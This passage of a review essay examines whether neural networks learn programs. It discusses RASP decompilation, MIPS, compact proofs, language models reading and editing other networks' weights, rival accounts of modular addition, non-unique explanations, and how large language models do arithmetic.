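They conclude that Transformers that generalise to longer inputs often run simple RASP programs, and that those that fail probably use more complicated methods. The extracted programs are good evidence for the first half. The contrast with the failing networks is harder to interpret, partly because the researchers compared programs and networks at lengths up to 150, where the failing networks make many errors. To match such a network, a short program would have to reproduce its errors, which may follow no simple pattern even if the network runs a simple procedure at its training lengths. When the researchers compared outputs only at the training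 lengths, they could decompile some of the failing networks, but not all.

Normalisation could also account for part of the contrast. The method requires replacing a network's normalisation with fixed numbers, which tends to be possible in networks that generalise. A network could run a short program and still fail at this step. This probably happened in one of the bracket tasks. The method recovered programs from the networks for nesting depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed on the network for depth 3 because of its normalisation, and it would be odd if only that depth lacked a short program. Huang and colleagues also pruned failing networks with their normalisation left in place, but this still had little success in most cases, so normalisation doesn't explain the whole contrast.

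Decompilation failed on five languages on which the networks generalised. This could be because the networks have no short program, because their normalisation is essential, or because their MLP layers combine several variables in a way that can't be split. These cases still show that generalising to longer inputs doesn't guarantee a program that this method can find.

A program can also pass the 90% threshold without capturing everything the network does. If a network answers 99% of inputs correctly and a program matches it on 90%, then on at least 9% of all inputs the network is right and the program is wrong. That is a serious gap for a task with a one-token answer, such as finding the most frequent letter. It matters less for copying, where a single wrong token spoils the match. A program that agrees with the network on 99.8% of individual tokens would match it on only about 90% of 50-token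 outputs. Keeping the shortest program that passes favours programs that leave something out, and a longer one may match the network more closely.

Pruning shows that the remaining lines are enough to reproduce most of the network's answers. It doesn't show that the network needs them, because the removed parts could contain another way of reaching the same answers. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues tested both whether the key frequencies were enough, by keeping only those, and whether the network needed them, by removing them. A similar test would make the decompiled programs more convincing. Some parts of a program are also new functions fitted to the network's outputs, so they match the network partly because they were fitted to do so.

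All the networks were small, with one to four layers, and each learned a single synthetic task. They follow the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with a learned vector for each position, which most current models do not use. The results extend the existence claim from a few hand-analysed networks to 17 tasks, with much less human effort. They are weaker evidence of how often training produces such programs, even on these tasks, because the researchers usually chose the best of several networks.

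### Programs from recurrent networks

Recurrent networks are easier to turn into code because they apply the same update at every step. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used this in a new method called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). MIPS trains a small recurrent network on a task, looks for a description of its internal state in a few bits or whole numbers, and records how each state and input lead to the next state. It then searches for a formula that fits this record and writes it as Python.

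For example, the internal state of a network that computes parity might fall into two groups, which MIPS could label 0 and 1. The record of updates would have four rows, one for each combination of state and input bit.

| State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The formula "next state = state XOR input" fits all four, and it works for strings of any length. MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 did not solve when asked to write a program.

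The main weakness of MIPS is that it needs the internal states to form a tidy pattern. If the states are spread out continuously, there is no small table from which to find a formula. The method also doesn't carry over directly to Transformers, which have no single state that they update at each step and often use shortcuts that combine many inputs at once. D-RASP avoids this problem by describing operations over the whole sequence.

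### Proofs as a test of understanding

Every test described so far relies on samples of inputs, and a sample can miss rare failures. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead tried to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, and used the length of the proof to judge how well they understood the network.

Suppose a one-layer Transformer has to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but doesn't require understanding how it works. Proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work. A short proof that guarantees high accuracy has to use structure in the weights.

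In this task, the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. A proof can check the attention scores for all 64 × 64 pairs of query and key tokens, then how much each copied number raises the score of each of the 64 possible answers. That takes thousands of checks instead of millions. If the correct answer's lead is always greater than the largest error from everything the explanation ignores, the model answers every input correctly.

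Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained networks. They found that shorter proofs seemed to need and provide more understanding of the mechanism, and that explanations closer to what the network did gave better guarantees. A vague explanation can pass a test on sampled inputs, but its gaps weaken the guarantee when it is used in a proof.

A proof is difficult because it has to allow for the worst case. Suppose the correct answer leads by 10 points, and the explanation ignores four small parts of the network that could each change the lead by up to 3 points. Together they could remove 12 points, so the proof fails, although in practice their effects might mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of such errors as a key obstacle. The problem will probably be worse in larger networks, which have more parts with no obvious structure.

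Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended this work to MLP layers in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They found that in some networks trained on modular addition, each neuron in effect computes the area of one narrow rectangle under a curve, and the layer adds these areas to approximate an integral. This let them bound the layer's behaviour without running it on every pair of numbers. The finding also explains how an MLP layer can produce the trigonometric terms the algorithm needs, which matching the layer's output to a formula does not explain.

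### Can a language model read the weights?

On 2 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post about GPT-6 Astra, a large language model that OpenAI had released in September. The post describes eight experiments in which Astra read, repaired or wrote the weights of other networks. Kundu (2026) lists the results in *Same Fix, Different Weights*. From weights printed as text, Astra named the game that each of four networks had learned to play. It also identified the attention heads that copy earlier text in three small language models. But it couldn't tell from weights alone which of two language models had been trained to flatter its users.

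Astra also wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a simple version of Breakout, a game in which a paddle returns a ball towards a wall of bricks. It did this in a single reply, without tools, and the network scored 517. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment during a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute. Their three Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307.

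They then asked two language models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to translate one of Astra's networks back into Python. They gave the models the weights and the game's rules and told them not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models also described the same method, which ignores the bricks: two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

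This match is much closer than the 90% required for D-RASP, but Astra designed a strategy first and then encoded it in the weights. Only 815 of the network's weights are nonzero, and many are so large that the units act as on-off switches. A network trained on the game in the usual way has almost no zero weights, and half of its weights are smaller than 0.08. Translating Astra's network back into code is therefore like recovering a program from weights compiled by Tracr. It shows that a language model can recover a clean program that was deliberately encoded in weights, but it isn't evidence that training produces such a program.

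Astra also did much worse at writing a network to recognise handwritten digits, a task with no obvious set of rules. Its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. A simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit reached 82.0%, and a trained network of the same design as Astra's reached 96.7%. Gradient descent evidently found a solution that Astra could not write down, but this result does not show whether that solution is a short program.

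### What it reads in trained networks

Goworek and colleagues tested reading on networks they had trained on three new games. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up from nine holes and the player has to walk to a mole and hit it. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but incorrectly inferred that the player collected a mole by stepping on it. In another game, it identified where an asteroid had to land but missed that the spaceship below was firing at it.

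The first layer explains much of this pattern. Each of its weights belongs to a known square of the board and a known type of object. If an object never appears on a square during training, the corresponding weights receive no gradient and stay small. The first layer is therefore close to a map of where objects appear, which a person can also see in a simple heatmap. Astra mostly missed what each action does, which depends on how the later layers combine this information. However, in one of three attempts at a shooting game, it correctly inferred that "up" and "down" fire shots, because those actions had strong weights even though the player never left its row.

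Kundu removed the map by using networks that read the memory of an Atari games console instead of a board. Claude Opus 5.5 still named the game in 14 of 20 attempts, although published notes on what each byte holds may have helped. Given a Python session, it also found the main copying head in all 15 attempts on small language models. But it guessed all 15 times that the training text was English, and only one of the three models had learned from English. It seems to recover mechanisms it can recognise or calculate from the weights, and to guess about anything else.

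*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, describing what its model does without examples as "local arithmetic plus priors". Size is another limit. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. Fazl Barez, a researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the ability probably came from training on earlier experiments in which people analysed networks. That would make the results less mysterious, but they would still be just as useful if the analyses are correct.

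### Does a successful edit show understanding?

The most widely reported experiment used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it runs out of space. Astra tested the model on practice problems and then changed 131,072 of its weights. The model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit was a causal intervention, and its success might suggest that Astra had found the procedure behind the repetition.

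Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared Astra's edit with ordinary training restricted to a few weights. With a shorter limit on the length of each answer, the original model scored 15.4%. Training only the 140 weights with the largest gradients raised this to 39.0%. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights barely helped, but training 139,750 random weights, about as many as Astra changed, raised the score to 43.4%. When an edit is that large, its location is weak evidence about where a behaviour comes from. The original model also scored 41.0% when it answered without a long chain of reasoning, so most of the improvement came from letting it finish problems it could already solve.

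Astra's edit did involve something related to the repetition. It acts on a single direction in the residual stream, and the affected neurons write 40–56% more along this direction when the model is looping than when it finishes an answer. But the edit doesn't simply remove the direction. The new weights are

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW,

where u is the direction, with length 1. An output of 1 along u becomes 1 − 6, or −5, so the edit reverses the signal and makes it five times as large.

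In Kundu's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 changed only the output stage of the same model, partly by making its choice of words more random, and raised the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. Syed found that Astra's edit and the gradient-trained one could also work together. With the longer limit that Takehi and colleagues had used, Astra's edit scored 52.1% alone and 62.2% with the larger trained edit added at half strength.

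## Is there only one program to be found?

When Huang and colleagues decompiled a network, they kept the shortest program that matched it on 90% of inputs. Other programs might have passed the same test with different steps, and then it would be unclear which of them the network runs. This problem concerns a single network with fixed weights, and is separate from whether networks trained separately on the same task learn different programs.

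### The Clock and the Pizza

Nanda and colleagues' network places numbers round a dial and adds their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method the Clock. They also describe another method, the Pizza, which they found in networks with a slightly different design. They trained one-layer Transformers on addition modulo 59. In some, they replaced the learned attention weights with constant ones, so the heads could add the embeddings of the two numbers but not multiply them. Unlike the Clock, the Pizza does not need this multiplication.

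The Pizza is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock face, modulo 12, with 0 at 0° and each number 30° further round.

1. **Take the midpoint.** To add 2 and 4, the network averages the points at 60° and 120°. The midpoint lies at 90°, which is half the sum of the angles, and its distance from the centre is 0.87.
2. **Treat opposite midpoints alike.** The sum 8 + 10 also gives 6, but its midpoint lies at 270°, on the other side of the centre. The MLP layer can compute absolute values, which removes this difference. The absolute horizontal coordinate minus the absolute vertical one is −0.87 for both pairs.
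3. **Compare with every answer.** In general, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so step 2 gives roughly the cosine of the summed angle, multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the sine. The network then scores each answer as the Clock does.

All the midpoints for one answer lie on a line through the centre, and the lines for different answers divide the disc into slices.

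The method has trouble when two numbers are opposite each other. Modulo 12, the midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both exactly at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. The formulas for the score of an answer c at frequency k show the same weakness:

Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but at frequency 1 the extra factor is only 0.027 for numbers that are 29 apart. The network therefore also needs frequencies at which those numbers are not nearly opposite.

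### Telling them apart

Both kinds of network answer every sum correctly, so Zhong and colleagues needed measurements that depend on the method. They used two.

| Measurement | What it compares | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | The effects on a score of small changes to a's embedding and to b's | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | Variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |

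The Pizza first adds the embeddings, so a change to either one has the same effect. The Clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The first network's low distance irrelevance is consistent with the Pizza formula, whose extra factor depends on a − b.

Zhong and colleagues also removed all but one circle of numbers from the embeddings. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula then accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. With one circle, that network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, and the network with learned attention got every sum right.

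They then mixed constant and learned attention in different proportions. As the learned share rose, the networks changed fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks needed a larger learned share before they changed. Some networks in between may use the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer Transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed the researchers' test for circles. The rest may still have learned familiar algorithms. The test requires each of the four main patterns in the embeddings to be almost a pure wave, so a network could fail just because one pattern mixed two frequencies. But the researchers also found embeddings shaped like lines and three-dimensional curves, and left the analysis of those networks to future work.

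### One approximate Chinese Remainder algorithm?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. The Chinese Remainder Theorem splits a calculation into smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. A network could find a sum modulo 91 by working out both remainders and picking the only number that fits them.

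This can't work for 59 or 113, because they are prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore replace cosets, which are sets of numbers that share a remainder, with "approximate cosets", which are sets of numbers that are close together on the dial at some frequency. In the modulo 113 network, the neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25 at frequency 14, and 59 and 88 at frequency 35. If one neuron responds to 9, 17 and 25 and another responds to 59, 17 and 88, only 17 activates both. Real neurons respond to much wider ranges, so the network needs more frequencies to single out one answer.

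The number it needs grows slowly. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network adds up cosines at m randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer beats every other answer by more than δm with probability at least ρ, as long as

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For a 90% chance of a lead above a tenth of the maximum score, six frequencies are enough modulo 113 and eight are enough modulo 1,130. In their experiments, the number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

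The researchers had first expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus was composite. Networks working modulo 66 were more likely to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, but they often learned only one of these, alongside others that don't divide 66 evenly. Neurons with either kind of frequency behaved alike. In networks of many sizes and depths, replacing each first-layer neuron with the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, both at the same frequency, usually preserved accuracy. Later layers of the Transformers needed more complicated waves.

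The approximate Chinese Remainder algorithm covers both the Clock and the Pizza partly because it doesn't specify how a network finds the approximate cosets, which is where the two differ. Its claim could still have been false, since networks whose neurons didn't follow waves would not fit it.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that even the disputed step is the same. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the MLP neurons by frequency and examined the values entering each group. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the values formed the disc of midpoints that the Pizza uses. A network that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, produced a doughnut-shaped surface. They conclude that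 the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

That conclusion seems too strong. In Nanda and colleagues' network, two attention heads formed products and the other two did not. A disc at this stage fits the heads that did not form products better than those that did. Zhong and colleagues' measurements also need an explanation. With one circle left, the accuracy of their Pizza network depended on a − b, but the accuracy of their Clock network did not. The two networks may start from the same disc and then process it differently.

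### The same algorithm in different neurons

*Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that the training method can change how many neurons carry out an algorithm without changing the algorithm. The experiments mainly used fully connected networks with 256 neurons in each of two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 31. To count the neurons in use, the researchers measured the size a of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated

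effective number of neurons = (Σa)² / Σa².

Four neurons with sizes 1, 1, 0 and 0 count as two, and four neurons of equal size count as four.

Ordinary training with Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, left about 154 effective neurons in the first hidden layer. The researchers then rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received an equally large learning signal. This raised the number to 254, while accuracy on held-out sums fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. With 2,048 neurons per layer, ordinary training left 332 effective neurons and rescaling left 2,046. Rescaling the gradients in a network that had already grokked also spread its computation over more neurons.

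Every training method that led to grokking produced the same Fourier computation, and the researchers' checks ruled out the Pizza algorithm. This may be compatible with the disc that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found, because the networks in this study received the two numbers side by side. Because of the difference in size, the spread-out networks coped better with the loss of random neurons, while the concentrated ones tolerated more pruning and learned subtraction about twice as fast.

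Whether two networks have learned the same program therefore depends on how much detail the description includes.

| Level of description | Clock and Pizza | Concentrated and spread-out networks |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Same | Nearly the same |
| Strategy: combine several frequencies | Same | Same |
| Steps: how the two angles are combined | Disputed | Same |
| Neurons: which ones do the work | Different | Different |

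A more detailed description is useful if it predicts something that a simpler one misses. The Pizza formula predicts which sums a damaged network will get wrong, and the effective number of neurons helps predict how much damage it can take. But the shared strategy is enough to explain why these networks have a low held-out loss. This fits Furman's hypothesis fairly well. He treats the similarity of separately trained networks as indirect evidence for learned programs, but allows that they may converge on a family of related programs rather than a single one.

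### Matrices or cosets?

Modular addition is a simple example of what mathematicians call a group. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, where "multiplying" two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other. In 2023, two teams gave different accounts of networks that had learned the multiplication tables of such groups.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. This extends the Clock, since rotating a point is also multiplication by a matrix. Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks use cosets instead. One coset contains the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place. If the first rearrangement is in this coset, and the second moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the combined rearrangement moves the first object to fifth place. Only 24 of the 120 possible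 answers do this, and tracking the other objects in the same way leaves only one.

McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues trained their networks under identical conditions, and they consider the matrix account refuted as a universal explanation. This reading favors their own theory, which extends the idea of cosets to approximate cosets. They have not tested the many groups between modular addition and rearrangements.

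The two accounts overlap, despite the dispute between them. We can write a rearrangement of five objects as a grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row 3, column 1 if the first object moves to third place. That entry is 1 for 24 of the 120 rearrangements, and those 24 form a coset. A neuron that tracks this entry therefore fits both accounts. To decide between them, researchers have to examine how later parts of the network combine such values. Chughtai and colleagues' account also allows for variation, since they found that different runs learned different sets of matrices, as *Grokking Can Be Steered* notes.

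### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked directly whether one network can support several explanations. They used networks so small that they could list the candidates. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. At least two short formulas do this:

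- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The researchers tried both of the usual ways to explain a network. In the first, they looked for circuits that compute XOR by themselves, then for logic gates that match the neurons in each circuit. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In the second, they started from two candidate formulas and looked for places in the network that passed every swap test. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

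A neuron can have two interpretations, because nothing in the neuron itself determines how high its value must be to count as "true". Suppose its value is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.6 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if values above 0.3 count as "true", and AND if only values above 0.75 do.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the formula-first method. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match under the formula-first method, and none had exactly one interpretation under the circuit-first method. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about four didn't reduce it further. In a larger network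 trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals overstate the disagreement, because the researchers count the same formula in two places as two explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise added in training, so a wrong interpretation has few chances to fail, whereas an explanation of the modular addition network has to fit 12,769 inputs. None of the networks in the study was a Transformer. Still, the results show that a perfect score on a swap test doesn't rule out other algorithms, and the researchers are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why it would.

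### When the alignment map does the work

A swap test needs a rule, called an alignment map, for finding the program's variables inside the network. The simplest kind picks out certain neurons. A more flexible kind converts the values in a layer to new coordinates, so researchers can swap some of these coordinates and then convert the result back.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost any network matches any algorithm perfectly if there is no limit on the map between them. The proof's assumptions are fairly weak. Roughly, different inputs must produce different values in the layer being mapped, and the remaining layers must be able to produce every possible answer.

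Consider again the program that adds three digits by computing s = a + b and then s + c. Even if the network's weights are random, a complicated enough map can pass the test as follows:

1. Identify the input from the values in the layer, and calculate s and c.
2. Replace s with its value from another input, and calculate the program's new answer.
3. Find values for the layer that make the rest of the network give this answer.

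The map does all the addition here. The network only supplies a distinct code for each input and a way to produce each output.

Sutter and colleagues found that this can happen in practice, using a task in which a language model has to complete a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to" with the right name. With a flexible map, both language models with random weights and small trained models that could not do the task matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of swaps. As training progressed, however, a simpler map was enough for a perfect match. This suggests that training brings a network's internal values closer to the algorithm, and that the complexity of the map is informative.

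The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the coordinates but can't carry out calculations like the ones above. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store each variable along particular directions. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store variables in other ways, in which case a linear map may miss a program that is really there. Unrestricted maps raise a problem similar to one with the Occam bound, where a language invented after seeing the data could give any table a short description. One could penalise complicated maps as the bound penalises long programs, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much accuracy should justify a given amount of complexity.

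This result is a serious problem for studies whose main evidence is a good match under a flexible map. It matters much less for the modular addition network. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which is linear and has no parameters to fit, and they also traced the steps through the weights.

### What would narrow the choice?

Requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test can rule out some rivals without leaving only one. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an account of the whole network, including evidence that the parts left out don't matter. The trigonometric account of modular addition does well by this standard. It fits the embeddings, the neurons and the final scores, and it predicts what happens when researchers keep or remove the key frequencies. But researchers still disagree about whether to call the method a Clock, a Pizza or an approximate Chinese Remainder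 algorithm.

Choosing the simplest explanation would help in some cases. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more component. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation also didn't narrow the options to one.

Another reply is that we may not need a unique explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which use different quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, if two programs predict the same result for every change a researcher can make to a network, researchers can use either one to predict or control it. They can then treat all such programs as a single equivalence class.

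This answer is reasonable for the hypothesis that Transformers learn programs. Finding two programs that pass the tests doesn't weaken the claim that the Transformer learned a program, but finding a lookup table that passes as well as a program does weaken it. For XOR, a program and a lookup table are hard to tell apart because the complete table has only four rows. For modular addition, removing the key frequencies already distinguished them.

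### Comparing networks without naming the program

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two networks run the same program without saying what the program is. They make a variant of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task, then check whether each network's internal values are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If both networks run the same program, the two outcomes should be about equally likely.

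The score, which they call congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s counts how often a network is at least as close to its own variant. If this happens in 190 of the 200 comparisons in 100 rounds, the score is 0.1. If it happens in 104, the score is 0.96.

They first tried the method on programs they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions in RASP, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each with different architectures and weights. Networks with the same solution had high congruity. Pairs of different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting solution averaged 0.01. The score can therefore reflect degrees of similarity, which is useful here because whether there is only one program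 depends on the level of description.

They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Average scores within the families were 0.73 and 0.92, while the average between families was 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But models in one family also share much of their design and training data, so comparing only two families can't show that their similarity comes from the algorithm.

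The method has some of the problems it is meant to avoid. To make variants of a language model, researchers have to know which parts don't matter, but Méloux and colleagues' results show that more than one circuit may qualify as the part that does. The comparison of internal values also allows only linear transformations, so it relies on the same kind of assumption as a linear alignment map. And a high score doesn't show that the networks run a program, since two networks could store the same table in similar ways.

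### The microprocessor argument

Most trained networks look much messier inside than the modular addition network, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Furman argues that this messiness isn't evidence against learned programs, using a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording as an analogy. They applied neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, the microprocessor that ran early Atari games. They recorded the activity of individual transistors and disabled them to see which games stopped working, but this did not show how the chip works. One transistor may help to calculate a score, draw a character and play a sound, so a list of what each transistor affects does not reveal the program.

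The analogy shows that a system can run a program even when standard tools find only a mess, but it gives no reason to think that any particular messy network does. We know the microprocessor runs programs because people designed it and wrote the games, and we have no such record for a trained network. The program's location also differs. A game's instructions are in memory, and the same transistors run every game, so disabling transistors tests the chip more than the game. A network's learned program would be in its weights, which researchers can read and change.

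Furman accepts that a failed search is usually some evidence that there is nothing to find. He thinks neural networks are an exception because their programs may not be organised around individual neurons. That is plausible, but if clean results support the hypothesis and messy ones never count against it, looking inside networks can only confirm it. More powerful tools don't necessarily solve this problem, since Sutter and colleagues got a perfect match with their maps even in random networks.

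The hypothesis can still be tested if researchers decide in advance what their tools are allowed to do and check how often those tools are right. They could hide known programs in networks with messy weights and count how many a method recovers. Sun and Toneva's variants of RASP programs are a start. The method should find no program in networks with random weights or in networks that have memorised random labels.

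If a method recovers 80% of hidden programs and never reports one that isn't there, a failed search is five times as likely in a network without a program as in a network with one. Repeated failures in networks that generalise would then be strong evidence against the generality claim. If the method recovers only 5% of hidden programs, a failure is almost equally likely in both cases. Furman's defence assumes that current tools are closer to 5% than to 80%. Huang and colleagues' method recovered programs for 17 tasks, so its failure on five others where the networks also generalised should be some evidence against the claim, at least for small networks.

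## Do large language models run programs or many local rules?

Most of the networks that researchers have turned into programs were small, and each was trained on one task. Large language models train on text about many subjects, and many of them can add two-digit numbers in a single forward pass without being trained specifically to add. Addition is a good test case because anyone can check the answers and work out what different methods would do inside the model. In 2024 and 2025, three teams studied how these models add, and each gave a different description.

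### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 on bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", using the four basic operations. The models treat each number as a single token, up to about 1,000 in Llama 3, so the input doesn't contain the separate digits.

The researchers looked for the parts that matter by replacing the output of one part at a time with its output on a different problem, then measuring how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In the 8-billion-weight Llama, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. When the researchers kept this circuit and set everything else to its average value, it retained 96% of the full model's performance,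 measured by the score of the right answer relative to the highest score. They used only problems that the full model got right, so the 96% doesn't cover the model's mistakes.

Within those MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough for most of the effect. Many of them respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it. For example, one neuron is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers from 140 to 165, and a third raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, then 158 would be the only number raised by all three, even though each neuron would also raise the scores of many wrong answers.

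Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule, such as "the answer is in this range" or "the first number is even". When they removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it usually fell less on other problems. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table.

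The rules predicted the model's errors poorly. Problems that Llama got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but those neurons had weaker effects, so their combined support for the right answer was slightly lower.

The researchers also checked whether the model switched methods during training, as happens in grokking. They examined Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest available checkpoint that was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually, and they found no sign of an earlier method that it replaced.

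These experiments are good evidence that the neurons cause the answers, but weaker evidence against an algorithm, because an algorithm spread over many neurons could produce the same patterns. For example, in the small network trained on modular addition, most neurons also respond to a pattern in the two numbers and no single neuron adds, but together the neurons carry out a Fourier algorithm. To tell a bag of rules from an algorithm, researchers have to look at how the neurons' outputs combine.

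### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, first examined how language models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers and found strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The vectors' component along one direction also rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily forward traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so they modelled the vector for a number a as a weighted combination of nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

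To add two numbers, the model can add their angles on each circle, as the small network does for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period T | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The answer is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The last digit is 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

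As in the small network, the extra circles help separate neighbouring answers, which are only 3.6° apart on the largest circle. None of the circles distinguishes 95 from 195, so the straight line has to do that.

The researchers tested the helix by running a model on one sum, replacing its vector for the first number with the fitted helix for a different number, and measuring how much this raised the score of the answer to the new sum. The next table compares this with the effect of swapping in the model's own vector for that number. The last column shows a baseline that keeps only the main directions in which the vectors vary.

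| Problem given to GPT-J | Effect of the helix | Effect of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 85% |
| Find x if x − a = 0 | 68% | 71% |

The helix does well on addition and subtraction but worse than the baseline on the other three problems, so the vectors probably contain something useful that the helix leaves out. To check for overfitting, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, and that helix had no causal effect.

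They then traced addition through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers use it to raise the answer's score. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads accounted for about 84% of the heads' combined effect.

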